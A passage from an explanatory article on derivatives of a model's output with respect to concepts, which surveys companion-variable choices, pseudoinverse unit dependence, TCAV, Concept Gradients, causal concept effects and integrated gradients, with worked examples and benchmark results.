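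$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right)_k = \frac{\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}\dfrac{\partial k}{\partial x_2} - \dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}\dfrac{\partial k}{\partial x_1}}{\dfrac{\partial c}{\partial x_1}\dfrac{\partial k}{\partial x_2} - \dfrac{\partial c}{\partial x_2}\dfrac{\partial k}{\partial x_1}}$$

The subscript is the quantity that stays fixed. The denominator is zero if k depends only on c, as $(x_1+x_2)^2$ would, because k then cannot stay fixed while c changes. The formula gives the same result if we describe the inputs with another pair of variables, as long as c and k remain the same quantities.

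An ordinary partial derivative also depends on which other variables are in the list, because those are held fixed. *The second fundamental confusion of calculus*, a forum post about an example from Roger Penrose's book *The Road to Reality*, describes what happens when $x_1$ stays in the list but $x_1 + x_2$ replaces $x_2$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ can change, even though $x_1$ has not. For the product at (2, 3), it drops from 3 to 1, because $x_2$ must now fall as $x_1$ rises. The derivative with respect to the new variable, $x_1 + x_2$, is 2, the same as the old derivative with respect to $x_2$. Calculus Subwiki's *Meaning of partial derivative depends on entire coordinate system* notes that this dependence also matters in economics, where people read a partial derivative as the effect of one variable with all else equal.

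Oregon State University's *Partial Derivatives*, a teaching guide, explains why students rarely notice the problem. Mathematics courses usually write functions only in terms of x and y, so it is clear that y stays constant when x varies. In thermodynamics, physicists put the derivative in parentheses and write the fixed variable as a subscript.

Heat capacity, the heat needed to warm something by one degree, shows why they do so. The temperature of a fixed amount of an ideal gas is proportional to its pressure times its volume, so temperature is itself a function of several variables. Warming one mole of helium by one degree takes about 12.5 joules if the volume stays constant and about 20.8 joules if the pressure does. The second figure is higher because the gas expands and uses some of the energy to push back its surroundings. Both heat capacities are derivatives of the same function:

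$$C_V = T\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial T}\right)_V, \qquad C_P = T\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial T}\right)_P$$

T is the temperature, V the volume, P the pressure and S the entropy. When the gas warms slowly, S rises by the heat supplied divided by T. Slowly compressing an insulated gas raises its temperature without heat, which corresponds to a heat capacity of zero. Physicists name the condition and use the value that fits the experiment, and do not treat any of these values as the true heat capacity.

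Even experts can disagree about which variables to hold constant. In *Experts' understanding of partial derivatives using the Partial Derivative Machine* (2014), physicists discussed how to measure derivatives on a device in which weights pull on strings. One of them thought the derivative of the position $x$ with respect to the force $F_x$ required holding the other force constant, whereas the derivative of $F_x$ with respect to $x$ required holding the other position constant. These two derivatives are generally not reciprocals, because they describe different changes to the device.

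A rule for how the inputs move together can replace a companion variable. A course table from the University of Illinois distinguishes the partial derivative, which varies one argument of a function, from the total derivative, which also includes the changes that this argument causes in the others. If $x_2$ always equals $1.5x_1$, raising $x_1$ slightly from 2 raises the product by about 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 6 times that amount and the sum by 2.5 times that amount. The derivative of the product with respect to the sum is therefore 6/2.5 = 2.4, as in the table's row for a fixed ratio.

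### When all directions agree

The choice of direction does not matter if the gradients of f and c are parallel. Suppose that $\nabla c$ is not zero at x. Then all permitted directions give the same derivative if and only if

$$\nabla f(x) = \lambda\,\nabla c(x)$$

for some number λ, and the derivative is λ.

If the gradients are parallel, then $\nabla f \cdot v = \lambda\,\nabla c \cdot v = \lambda$ for every permitted v. To prove the converse, we write $\nabla f = \lambda\nabla c + r$, where r is perpendicular to $\nabla c$. Adding $ar$ to v leaves the rate of c unchanged, because $\nabla c \cdot r = 0$, but changes the derivative of f by $a|r|^2$. If the derivative is the same for every permitted v, r must therefore be zero. If r is not zero, a suitable choice of a gives the derivative any value at all. So unless v is restricted further, the derivative has either one possible value or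 every possible value.

If f depends on the inputs only through c, so that $f(x) = \varphi(c(x))$, the chain rule gives $\nabla f = \varphi'(c)\,\nabla c$. The gradients of f and c are then parallel everywhere, and the derivative of f with respect to c is $\varphi'(c)$. Conversely, if the gradients are parallel throughout a region where $\nabla c$ is never zero, then f is constant along any path in the region that keeps c constant, so near each point f is a function of c alone.

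Parallel gradients at a single point guarantee much less. The gradient of the product is $(x_2, x_1)$, which is parallel to (1, 1) wherever $x_1 = x_2$. At (2, 2), the derivative of the product with respect to the sum is 2 along every direction that changes the sum. The product is still not a function of the sum, since (1, 3) has the same sum as (2, 2) but a product of 3 instead of 4. Direction matters for larger steps. From (2, 2), raising the sum by 1 through $x_1$ alone raises the product by 2, while splitting the increase equally between the variables raises it by 2.25.

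A similar ambiguity affects experiments. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, examine it in a hypothetical example, which Casini et al. (2021) call a classic. Total cholesterol combines two types, HDL and LDL. In the first version, HDL prevents heart disease and LDL causes it. In the second, only the total matters:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease, first version | Risk of heart disease, second version |
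|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the first version, raising the total from low to medium can reduce the risk from 0.4 to 0.1 or double it to 0.8, depending on which type rises. In the second version, which corresponds to parallel gradients, the risk is 0.3 whichever type rises. However, the total determines only the risk of heart disease, not the risk of another disease that depends on HDL alone.

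For the effect in the first version, Spirtes and Scheines consider giving the whole range of possible risks, putting probabilities on the underlying combinations, or answering "can't tell". They reject the option of reporting only a single number, with no further explanation. A randomised trial of one cholesterol drug would produce such a number without revealing that another drug might have the opposite effect.

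Averaging over the data correctly predicts the risk for someone about whom we know only the total, but it doesn't give the effect of setting the total to a particular value. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, so the average risk among people with a medium total is about 0.61. Neither way of setting the total to medium produces this risk.

The second version depends on two risks being exactly equal. Spirtes and Scheines note that a common assumption in causal inference, called faithfulness, excludes such coincidences, so they relax it to allow cases like this one. A model trained on the separate variables will also rarely have a gradient exactly parallel to a concept's, unless its designers make it use the variables only through that concept.

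### Several concepts at once

With several concepts, each can serve as a companion for the others. Let there be m concepts $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and d variables. The Jacobian J is the matrix with one row for each concept and one column for each variable, and its entries are the partial derivatives $\partial c_i/\partial x_j$. Raising concept j at a rate of 1 while the other concepts stay constant requires a direction with

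$$Jv = e_j$$

where $e_j$ has a 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else.

If there are as many concepts as variables and J has an inverse, this equation has exactly one solution, column j of $J^{-1}$. All the derivatives together are

$$\nabla f(x)^{\top} J^{-1}$$

For the sum and difference of two variables,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^{-1} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

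and the product has derivatives of 2.5 and 0.5 at (2, 3). These values are unique, but only for this pair of concepts. Replacing the difference with the ratio would change the derivative with respect to the sum to 2.4.

If there are fewer concepts than variables, there is normally more than one solution. In a model with 50 variables, a single concept needs 49 others to make the solution unique. If an analyst has formulas for wealth and family size that together use four columns of the Titanic data, keeping family size constant while wealth rises still leaves two independent ways to adjust those columns.

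The choice is harmless if $\nabla f$ is a linear combination of the gradients of the concepts, because the concepts then contain all the information needed to compute $f$. An example is $f = (x_1 + x_2)x_3$ with the concepts $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_3$. There are only two concepts for three variables, but the derivative with respect to the first concept is always $x_3$, because $f$ depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ only through their sum.

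Redundant concepts cause the opposite problem. If the list contains $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$, the sum cannot change while the other two stay constant, so $Jv = e_j$ has no solution for the sum. The gradient of the product $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3) is still a combination of the three concept gradients, with coefficients 3, 2 and 0, or 0, −1 and 3, or infinitely many other sets. None of these sets gives the effect of changing one concept with the others fixed, since no such change exists.

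Concepts that are almost redundant have unique derivatives, but these can be very large. With the concepts $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 1.01x_2$, the derivatives of the product are 103 and −100. To raise the first concept by 1 without changing the second, $x_1$ must rise by 101 and $x_2$ must fall by 100. These derivatives are the correct rates for that change, but hardly anyone reading an explanation based on them would have that change in mind.

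### The shortest direction

When nobody has named the companions, a common default is the shortest permitted direction. Every direction with $\nabla c \cdot v = 1$ consists of $\nabla c/|\nabla c|^2$ plus some vector at right angles to $\nabla c$, which can only add length. The shortest direction and its derivative are therefore

$$v = \frac{\nabla c}{|\nabla c|^2}, \qquad \left.\frac{df}{dc}\right|_v = \frac{\nabla f \cdot \nabla c}{|\nabla c|^2}$$

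For the product and the sum, this gives 5/2 = 2.5, the same value as keeping the difference fixed. With several concepts, the corresponding choice is to use the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which exists for every matrix, in place of the inverse. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the pseudoinverse to explain neural networks.

The shortest direction gives the correct value when the gradients are parallel. Otherwise, it depends on what counts as short, and therefore on the units of the inputs. Suppose that we measure $x_1$ in units ten times smaller, as when a length in centimetres becomes a length in millimetres. The new variable is $u = 10x_1$, so the input (2, 3) becomes (20, 3). The function and the concept are still the same quantities, $f = ux_2/10$ and $c = u/10 + x_2$, but their gradients are now (0.3, 2) and (0.1, 1). The derivative becomes

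$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 1}{0.1^2 + 1^2} = \frac{2.03}{1.01} \approx 2.01$$

Changing c through $x_1$ now takes ten times as many units, so the shortest direction relies almost entirely on $x_2$. Measuring $x_1$ in units ten times larger than the original would instead give about 2.99. By choosing the units, an analyst could obtain any value between 2 and 3 without changing the model, the input or the concept. The derivatives with a named companion do not depend on the units. If the difference $x_1 - x_2$ stays fixed, the derivative is 2.5 whatever units are used for the inputs.

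Uhlmann (2018), in *A Generalized Matrix Inverse that is Consistent with Respect to Diagonal Transformations*, explains that the pseudoinverse is consistent under rotations of the coordinates but not under separate changes of unit for each variable. In one example, when a new unit doubles the recorded values of one of two variables, an entry of the pseudoinverse changes from 0.5 to 0.32, although correct conversion would leave it at 0.5. Uhlmann criticises the almost automatic use of the pseudoinverse in problems whose variables have unrelated units.

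Uhlmann also derives an alternative that does not depend on units. It first rescales the rows and columns of the matrix so that, ignoring signs, the nonzero entries in each row and each column multiply to 1. It then takes the pseudoinverse and converts the result back to the original scale. For a single concept that depends on all d variables, this simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f/\partial x_i}{\partial c/\partial x_i}$$

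which is the plain average of the answers from changing one variable at a time. For the product, it is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 in either set of units.

This average has its own weakness, because it makes every variable contribute equally to the rise in c, however little c depends on it. For the concept $x_1 + 0.01x_2$, $x_2$ has to rise by 50 to contribute half of a unit rise in c, so the derivative of the product is 101.5. If the coefficient of $x_2$ is exactly zero, the method leaves $x_2$ out and the derivative falls to 3.

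Another option is to divide each variable by its standard deviation before finding the shortest direction. If the standard deviations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 2, the derivative of the product with respect to the sum is 2.2. The derivative then no longer depends on the units but does depend on the data, so the same model and input could have a different derivative in another population.

Other changes in how the data are recorded can still alter the derivative under both the pseudoinverse and Uhlmann's alternative. If a bank stores the total $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2$ instead of the two separate counts, both methods hold $x_2$ fixed as the companion of the total, and the derivative rises from 2.5 to 3. The format of the data therefore still determines the choice of companions. For a concept such as a household's total income, it seems better to ask what change the reader has in mind. A raise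 for one earner keeps the other's income fixed, while equal percentage raises keep the ratio of the two incomes fixed.

### Where there is no derivative

Where $\nabla c = 0$, as at (0, 0) for the concept $c = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, no direction makes c rise at a rate of 1. Near such a point, the derivative can be very large. For example, if $f = x$ and $c = x^2$, the derivative is $1/(2x)$, which equals 1 at x = 0.5 and 100 at x = 0.005. If $f = 3c$, the derivative should be 3 everywhere, because the output always changes three times as much as the concept, but the formula for the shortest direction gives 0/0 where $\nabla c = 0$.

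Thresholds create a similar problem. Suppose a concept is 1 for incomes above $50,000 and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is zero on both sides of the threshold and does not exist at the threshold. The maximum of two variables has a gradient except where they are equal, but only the larger variable has a nonzero partial derivative, so a slight change in the smaller one does not affect the concept.

The model can also lack useful derivatives. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which splits the inputs into regions and gives a constant output in each region. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, as is its derivative with respect to any smooth concept. For the forests trained on the Titanic data, this derivative would be zero for wealth and family size, even though both affect the predictions.

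For whole-number variables, an analyst can use finite steps, like the forward differences mentioned earlier. The analyst chooses a step v that raises the concept by 1 and computes $f(x+v) - f(x)$, but must still choose companions. If FAMILY is the total number of relatives aboard, either one more sibling or one more parent raises it from 0 to 1 for Johnny D, the boy travelling alone on the Titanic. The ranges that Patil and Främling found imply that one more sibling could raise his predicted chance of survival by at most 0.2 percentage points and might lower it by as much as 25. One more parent could not lower it and might raise it by as much as 24. The effect of one more relative could therefore be positive or negative, depending on whether a sibling or a parent joined him.

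For some concepts, an analyst cannot define even a finite step without making further decisions. In Patil and Främling's example, WEALTH includes cabin class, a categorical variable. To raise WEALTH by one unit, an analyst would first have to decide how to weigh a move from second to first class against a more expensive ticket, and where to place the deck crew on the scale.

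## Estimating concept derivatives in neural networks

A derivative with respect to a concept requires a function that computes the concept. It is very hard to write a formula that takes the pixels of a photograph and measures how striped an animal is, but pictures of striped things are easy to collect, so researchers train a concept function on labelled examples and differentiate it. They usually work in one of the network's hidden layers, where a concept may be easier to separate from everything else than in the pixels.

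### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the most widely used method. An analyst chooses a layer, runs the network on pictures that show the concept and on random pictures, and records the layer's activations, the numbers its units compute. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector v of length 1 perpendicular to this boundary.

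Let a be the activations for one picture and f(a) the output that the rest of the network computes from them, such as its score for "zebra". The sensitivity to the concept is the directional derivative

$$S = \nabla f(a) \cdot v$$

Testing with CAVs (TCAV) gives a concept a score for each class, which is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive. A score of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. Even a random set of pictures produces some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a different set of random comparison pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

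To test the method, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then measured how well each network classified pictures without captions, which showed how much it relied on the image. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely followed this measure. They also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels. These people correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

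The sensitivity S measures the change in output per unit of distance between activations, not per unit of the concept, so it is not yet a derivative with respect to the concept. *Concept Gradients* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the output $0.1c_0 + c_1$, where the concepts have derivatives of 0.1 and 1. Suppose a hidden layer stores $c_0/100$ and $c_1$. A step of length 1 along the first activation raises $c_0$ by 100 and the output by 10, so the sensitivities are 10 and 1, and the less important concept appears ten times as important. TCAV scores contain even less information about size, since the TCAV score for stripes would be 1 even if stripes raised the zebra score by only a millionth in every picture.

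### Concept Gradients

Bai and colleagues replace the linear classifier with a concept function g that can be non-linear, and they correct the units. Their method has four steps:

1. Copy the network and freeze the copy's layers up to the chosen one, so that the original and the copy compute the same activations a there.
2. Train the copy's remaining layers to predict the concept from labelled examples. These layers become g(a).
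3. For the input to be explained, compute the gradients of f and g with respect to a.
4. Combine the two gradients.

By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the concept is the gradient of f multiplied by the rate at which each activation changes with the concept. The network does not supply this rate, because g runs in the other direction, from activations to concept. With a single activation, one can simply divide f′(a) by g′(a). With many, Bai and colleagues use the pseudoinverse of the gradient of g, which gives

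$$CG = \frac{\nabla g(a) \cdot \nabla f(a)}{|\nabla g(a)|^2}$$

In the example above, this formula returns the correct values, 0.1 and 1. If g is linear, the result is the CAV sensitivity divided by the length of the classifier's weight vector, so both methods always give the same sign.

If the output depends on the activations only through the concept, the formula gives the true derivative. Otherwise, it gives the derivative along the shortest change in activations that raises the concept by a given amount. Bai and colleagues argue that using the shortest change avoids overestimating the concept's importance, but the shortest change does not necessarily have the smallest effect on the output.

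Yes/no labels do not determine the concept's unit. A classifier can report its confidence as log odds or as a probability. At a probability of 0.5, the derivative with respect to the probability is 4 times the derivative with respect to the log odds. At 0.993 it is about 150 times as large, because the probability barely rises as the log odds increase. The derivative has the same sign in either unit, but its size means little unless the analyst reports the unit.

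### Tests of Concept Gradients

In their earlier preprint, Bai and colleagues tested Concept Gradients on a function with known derivatives. The two concepts were $c_0 = \sin(0.5388x_0)$ and $c_1 = \sin(0.9198x_1)$, and the target was $0.3633c_0 + 0.2271c_1$, so its derivatives with respect to the concepts are 0.3633 and 0.2271 at every input. They trained one network on the target and one on each concept. The mean squared error of the estimated derivatives was 0.0036 for Concept Gradients and between 0.035 and 0.066 for CAVs in three layers. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 0.06 for Concept Gradients and at least 0.19 for CAVs.

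Part of this gap comes from units, since a CAV sensitivity would usually differ from these values even if the concepts were linear. The test also avoids the hardest problem, which is deciding what to hold fixed, because each concept depends on a different input and the shortest change that raises one concept leaves the other unchanged.

The main benchmark in the published paper uses about 11,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for 112 attributes such as bill shape and eye colour. Bai and colleagues trained three standard image networks to recognise the species and ranked the attributes by their scores, for single pictures and for whole species. They then measured recall at 30, the share of the bird's labelled attributes that appear among the 30 highest scores. A random ranking would give a recall of about 0.27.

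| Network | CAV, single pictures | Concept Gradients, single pictures | TCAV, species | Concept Gradients, species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.556 | 0.612 | 0.619 | 0.790 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.592 | 0.827 |
| VGG16 | 0.525 | 0.637 | 0.628 | 0.872 |

The non-linear concept functions also predicted the attributes more accurately, at about 0.79 compared with 0.70 to 0.73 for the linear ones. The paper's printed formula divides the number of attributes found by 30, not by the number of labelled attributes, but Bai and colleagues cannot have computed the results this way. For Inception v3, it would imply an average of 18.4 correct attributes in the top 30 and 39.5 in the top 50, which would put 21 attributes in the 20 additional places.

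A more serious problem is that the labels describe the bird rather than the network. If a network recognised a gull by its bill and ignored its eyes, a perfect explanation would give eye colour a low score, and the benchmark would count this as a mistake. The benchmark also barely tests whether the derivatives have the right size. When Bai and colleagues left out the division by $|\nabla g|^2$, recall at 30 for single pictures fell only from 0.612 to 0.601. The results for species did not change, because they use only the derivatives' signs.

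In a medical example, Bai and colleagues used the records of 1,700 heart attack patients. One model predicted death from 112 measurements and items of medical history, and others predicted complications from the same data. They compared the scores with published descriptions of each complication's risk:

| Complication | Concept Gradients | CAV |
|---|---|---|
| Another heart attack | 3.47 | 2.55 |
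| Chronic heart failure | 3.27 | −1.26 |
| Rupture of the heart muscle | 1.62 | 6.52 |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 0.91 | 1.90 |
| Dressler syndrome | 0.32 | −2.85 |
| Angina after the heart attack | −1.40 | −2.85 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that Concept Gradients largely match the literature, and the CAV score for heart failure does look wrong. However, the source they quote describes rupture as "usually fatal", which fits the CAV ranking better. Agreement with medical knowledge also does not prove that an explanation describes the model, since the model could be wrong about a complication.

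### Choosing a layer

The derivative depends on the choice of layer because the shortest change in one layer may not be the shortest in another. Bai and colleagues defend the shortest change using a model that returns colour minus shape. If a layer stores colour and shape separately, the shortest change raises colour and leaves shape unchanged, which gives a derivative of 1. But if the layer stores colour and the sum of colour and shape, the shortest change raises colour and keeps the sum fixed, so shape falls and the derivative is 2. The layer therefore determines the companion variables without anyone choosing them.

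Bai and colleagues look for a layer that contains enough information to predict the concept but little else. They start at the end of the network and retrain one more layer at a time until the concept function g stops getting more accurate. Going further back gives g more ways to predict the concept from information that f does not use. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the gradients of g varied more if retraining began in an earlier layer. On the bird data, Concept Gradients worked best with the activations of the penultimate layer.

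The CAVs for one concept can similarly be inconsistent between layers. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) derives conditions under which this happens, which helps explain why CAV-based methods can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same network.

### One concept or several

An analyst with several concepts can compute each derivative separately or use the pseudoinverse to compute them all together. Bai and colleagues compare the two methods for the output $x_0 + x_1$ with the concepts $c_0 = x_0$ and $c_1 = x_0 + 0.1x_1$. The derivatives with respect to $c_0$ and $c_1$ are 1 and 1.1/1.01 ≈ 1.09 (printed as 1.01 in the paper) when computed separately, and −9 and 10 when computed together. The −9 arises because raising $c_0$ by 1 without changing $c_1$ requires $x_1$ to fall by 10, so the output falls by 9.

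On the bird data with Inception v3, calculating the derivatives jointly instead of separately reduced recall at 30 from 0.612 to 0.345 for single pictures and from 0.783 to 0.409 for species. Bai and colleagues therefore recommend separate calculations, which agree better with human labels. The joint derivatives can still be correct measurements of the effect of one attribute while 111 others stay the same, but that is a strange effect to measure when many attributes occur together. Separate derivatives, however, count shared effects more than once. In the example, both concepts get credit for $x_0$, so an analyst cannot add their effects.

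### Accurate concept functions with misleading gradients

The formula depends on the gradient of the concept function g, but training usually evaluates only g's predictions. Suppose that two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, both equal the concept for every realistic input. A function that returns $a_1$ and one that returns $a_2$ would then both predict the concept perfectly. If the network's output is $a_1$, the formula gives a derivative with respect to the concept of 1 with the first function and 0 with the second. Both calculations also change one activation without the other, which no realistic input does.

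In a separate test on the bird data, with gradients taken at the input, Bai and colleagues found that accurate concept functions differed widely in recall. A concept function that started from the weights of the bird classifier had an accuracy of 0.972 and a recall at 30 of 0.872. One that started from a general image network had an accuracy of 0.916 but a recall of only 0.577. They attribute the gap to the difference in accuracy. Which parts of the input each function uses probably matters too, since they found that concept functions with a different architecture from the bird classifier also did much worse.

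Concept Gradients can give the wrong derivative even when the concept function is unique and perfect. Suppose a layer contains $a_1 = c + e$ and $a_2 = e$, where c is the concept and e is an unrelated disturbance, such as the brightness of the picture. The function $g = a_1 - a_2$ recovers c exactly by subtracting the disturbance. If the output is $a_2$, changing the concept in the picture has no effect on it. But the shortest change that raises g by 1 increases $a_1$ by 0.5 and reduces $a_2$ by 0.5, so Concept Gradients return −0.5 instead of 0.

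*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for CAVs. A classifier's weights separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it, so they also respond to unrelated signals that help separate the two sets. Pahde and colleagues instead use the difference between the mean activations of the two sets. In the example, if e has the same mean in both sets, this difference points along $a_1$ alone and gives the correct derivative of 0.

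They added or removed a concept in otherwise identical pictures and recorded how the activations moved. The difference of means was closer to this movement than the classifier's vector was in every layer they tested, although the classifier separated the two sets better. They also trained networks on artificial birds whose species depended on a single body part, so the TCAV score for that part should be as far from 0.5 as possible. In two of the three networks, only the difference of means achieved this, and in the third every method did.

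The difference of means mixes correlated concepts together. If the pictures of striped animals contain more grass than the other pictures, the vector for stripes also points towards grass. Neither method can determine from such pictures which part of the difference is due to the stripes.

### Causal concept effects

Another approach is to change the concept in the input and measure what happens to the output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C as

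$$CaCE = E[f \mid do(C=1)] - E[f \mid do(C=0)]$$

The do-notation means setting the concept to the given value, rather than selecting pictures that already have it. The effect is a finite difference, so it can be large even where the derivative is zero. Computing it also requires a rule for changing the concept. Goyal and colleagues assume that one can change a concept without changing any others, but note that this assumption fails for mutually exclusive concepts.

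They tested TCAV on pictures where they could make such changes directly. In one data set, a network had to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour. In another, it had to distinguish bathrooms from showers, and the concept was an object pasted onto the picture. The table also shows estimates from a generative network, which learned to produce pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept.

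| Task | Pictures with the concept in each class | True effect | Estimated effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The last column is on a different scale, since a TCAV score is a share of pictures, with a neutral value of 0.5. A score of 1.00 therefore does not contradict an effect of 0.58. The score of 0.76 in the first row is more misleading, because changing the colour had no effect on the network's output. Goyal and colleagues attribute this score to the correlation between colour and class in the data. Their generative network can produce the same error. For instance, if cars and bicycles usually appear together, it may add cars to a picture when it is meant to add bicycles.

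For photographs, nobody knows the true effect of most concepts. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this problem with artificial texts. They specify how concepts influence one another, and a language model turns the concept values into a job applicant's personal statement, a nurse's interview or a patient's description of symptoms. To change a concept, they give it a new value, update the concepts that depend on it and regenerate the text with the same template and fictional author.

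This procedure defines a different effect than Goyal and colleagues do. In the job applications, gender influences education and work experience, so changing the applicant's gender can change these too. The effect of gender then includes its indirect effects through them, as a total derivative would.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Toker and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on five language models, using more than 3,200 pairs of texts. They measured the average distance between the true and estimated effects, where 0 is perfect. They also measured how often a method correctly identified which of two concept changes raises the probability of a given answer more. Random guesses would be right about half the time.

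The best method searched for a similar text that already had the new concept value and compared the model's outputs for the two texts. It measured similarity with a network trained on the same task. Its average error was 0.34, and it ordered 74% of the comparisons correctly. Asking a language model to rewrite the text with the new concept value had an error of 0.55 and ordered 49% of the comparisons correctly.

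Toker and colleagues tested a method that combines TCAV with Shapley values, but only on its overall ranking of concepts. They did not test Concept Gradients. In each of the two examples they print, the combined method found one of the three most important concepts, while the matching method found two in one example and all three in the other. The texts are artificial, so these results may not carry over to real applications or medical records.

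Other recent tests change a model's activations instead of its input. *NeuroFaith* (2025) represents each concept by a difference of mean activations and estimates its importance by erasing it from the model's activations, without computing gradients. *Why Fake?* (2026) examines networks that detect manipulated images. It splits the activations into a base part and concept coefficients, combines the base part of one picture with the coefficients of another, and checks whether the prediction follows the coefficients. It concludes that the coefficients capture the features the detector uses. But a mixture of two pictures' activations may not correspond to any possible picture, a difficulty these tests share with gradients.

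Reliability also varies between concepts. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) compares explanations of medical images based on outlines of structures in the image with explanations based on a model that links images with language. The outline-based explanations were more faithful for lesions in several data sets, while the language-based ones were particularly consistent for blood vessels. The paper recommends checking each concept individually.

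Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *FaCT* that explanations added after training are not always faithful to the model. They build an image classifier in which one can trace each concept's contribution to the output exactly. Its accuracy remains competitive, and users found its concepts easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. However, an analyst who has to explain an existing network would need to replace it to use this approach.

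## Shapley values and integrated gradients with concepts as variables

An analyst can give a quantity like $c = x_1 + x_2$ an additive score instead of a derivative by making $c$ one of the model's variables. The usual formulas then apply unchanged, as long as $c$ and the other variables together determine the input.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients turns derivatives into amounts. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of variable i as

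$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to x. The integral is the average derivative along this line, and the factor in front is the distance the variable moves. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) with the baseline (0, 0), the line passes through the points (2α, 3α), where the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 3α. Its average is 1.5, so the score of $x_1$ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The average derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 1, so its score is 3 × 1 = 3.

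Averaging corrects a weakness of the plain gradient. In an example from the paper, a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline, x = 0. Integrated gradients gives x a score of 1, because the scores always sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output.

Shapley values with a fixed baseline also average over paths. Each path changes one variable at a time from its baseline value to its actual value, and there is one path for every order of the variables. The two methods agree on the product but not on every function. For the minimum of two variables at (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$ because it is the smaller variable all along the line, while each variable has a Shapley value of 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues say that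 preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples to the original claims, and give four sets of conditions that do identify the method uniquely within a class of attribution methods. All these results assume a fixed list of variables, so they cannot determine which concepts belong on it.

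### Replacing the inputs with concepts

Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, describe the change of variables in general form. Let T be a function that turns the inputs x into a list of new quantities s, and suppose that T has an inverse, so that each s belongs to exactly one x. The model as a function of the new quantities is

$$f'(s) = f\bigl(T^{-1}(s)\bigr)$$

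An analyst can explain f′ with any attribution method. The model needs no retraining, because each calculation converts s back into ordinary inputs before running f.

For the product, c needs one companion variable. The table shows three possible choices at (2, 3), with the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores in every row.

| Variables | Model in these variables | Score of c | Score of the companion |
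|---|---|---|---|
| c and k = x₁ − x₂ | (c² − k²)/4 | 6.25 | −0.25 |
| c and x₂ | (c − x₂)x₂ | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| c and x₁ | x₁(c − x₁) | 5 | 1 |

In the first row, the model is a sum of one function of c and one function of k, so the scores are the values of those functions, 25/4 and −1/4. In the second row, c and $x_2$ interact. The output is 0 with c = 5 and $x_2 = 0$, −9 with c = 0 and $x_2 = 3$, and 6 with both at their actual values. So c contributes 0 if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, for an average of 7.5. The contributions of $x_2$, in the same order, are −9 and 6, which average −1.5.

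The scores of c differ because its derivatives do. For concepts that are linear in the inputs, integrated gradients gives

$$IG_c = \bigl(c(x) - c(x')\bigr)\int_0^1 \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right)_{\text{companions}} d\alpha$$

At (2, 3), these derivatives are again 2.5, 3 and 2 for the three rows of the table. Each grows linearly from 0 at the baseline, so its average along the line is half its final value. The sum c rises by 5, so the three scores are 5 × 1.25 = 6.25, 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 and 5 × 1 = 5.

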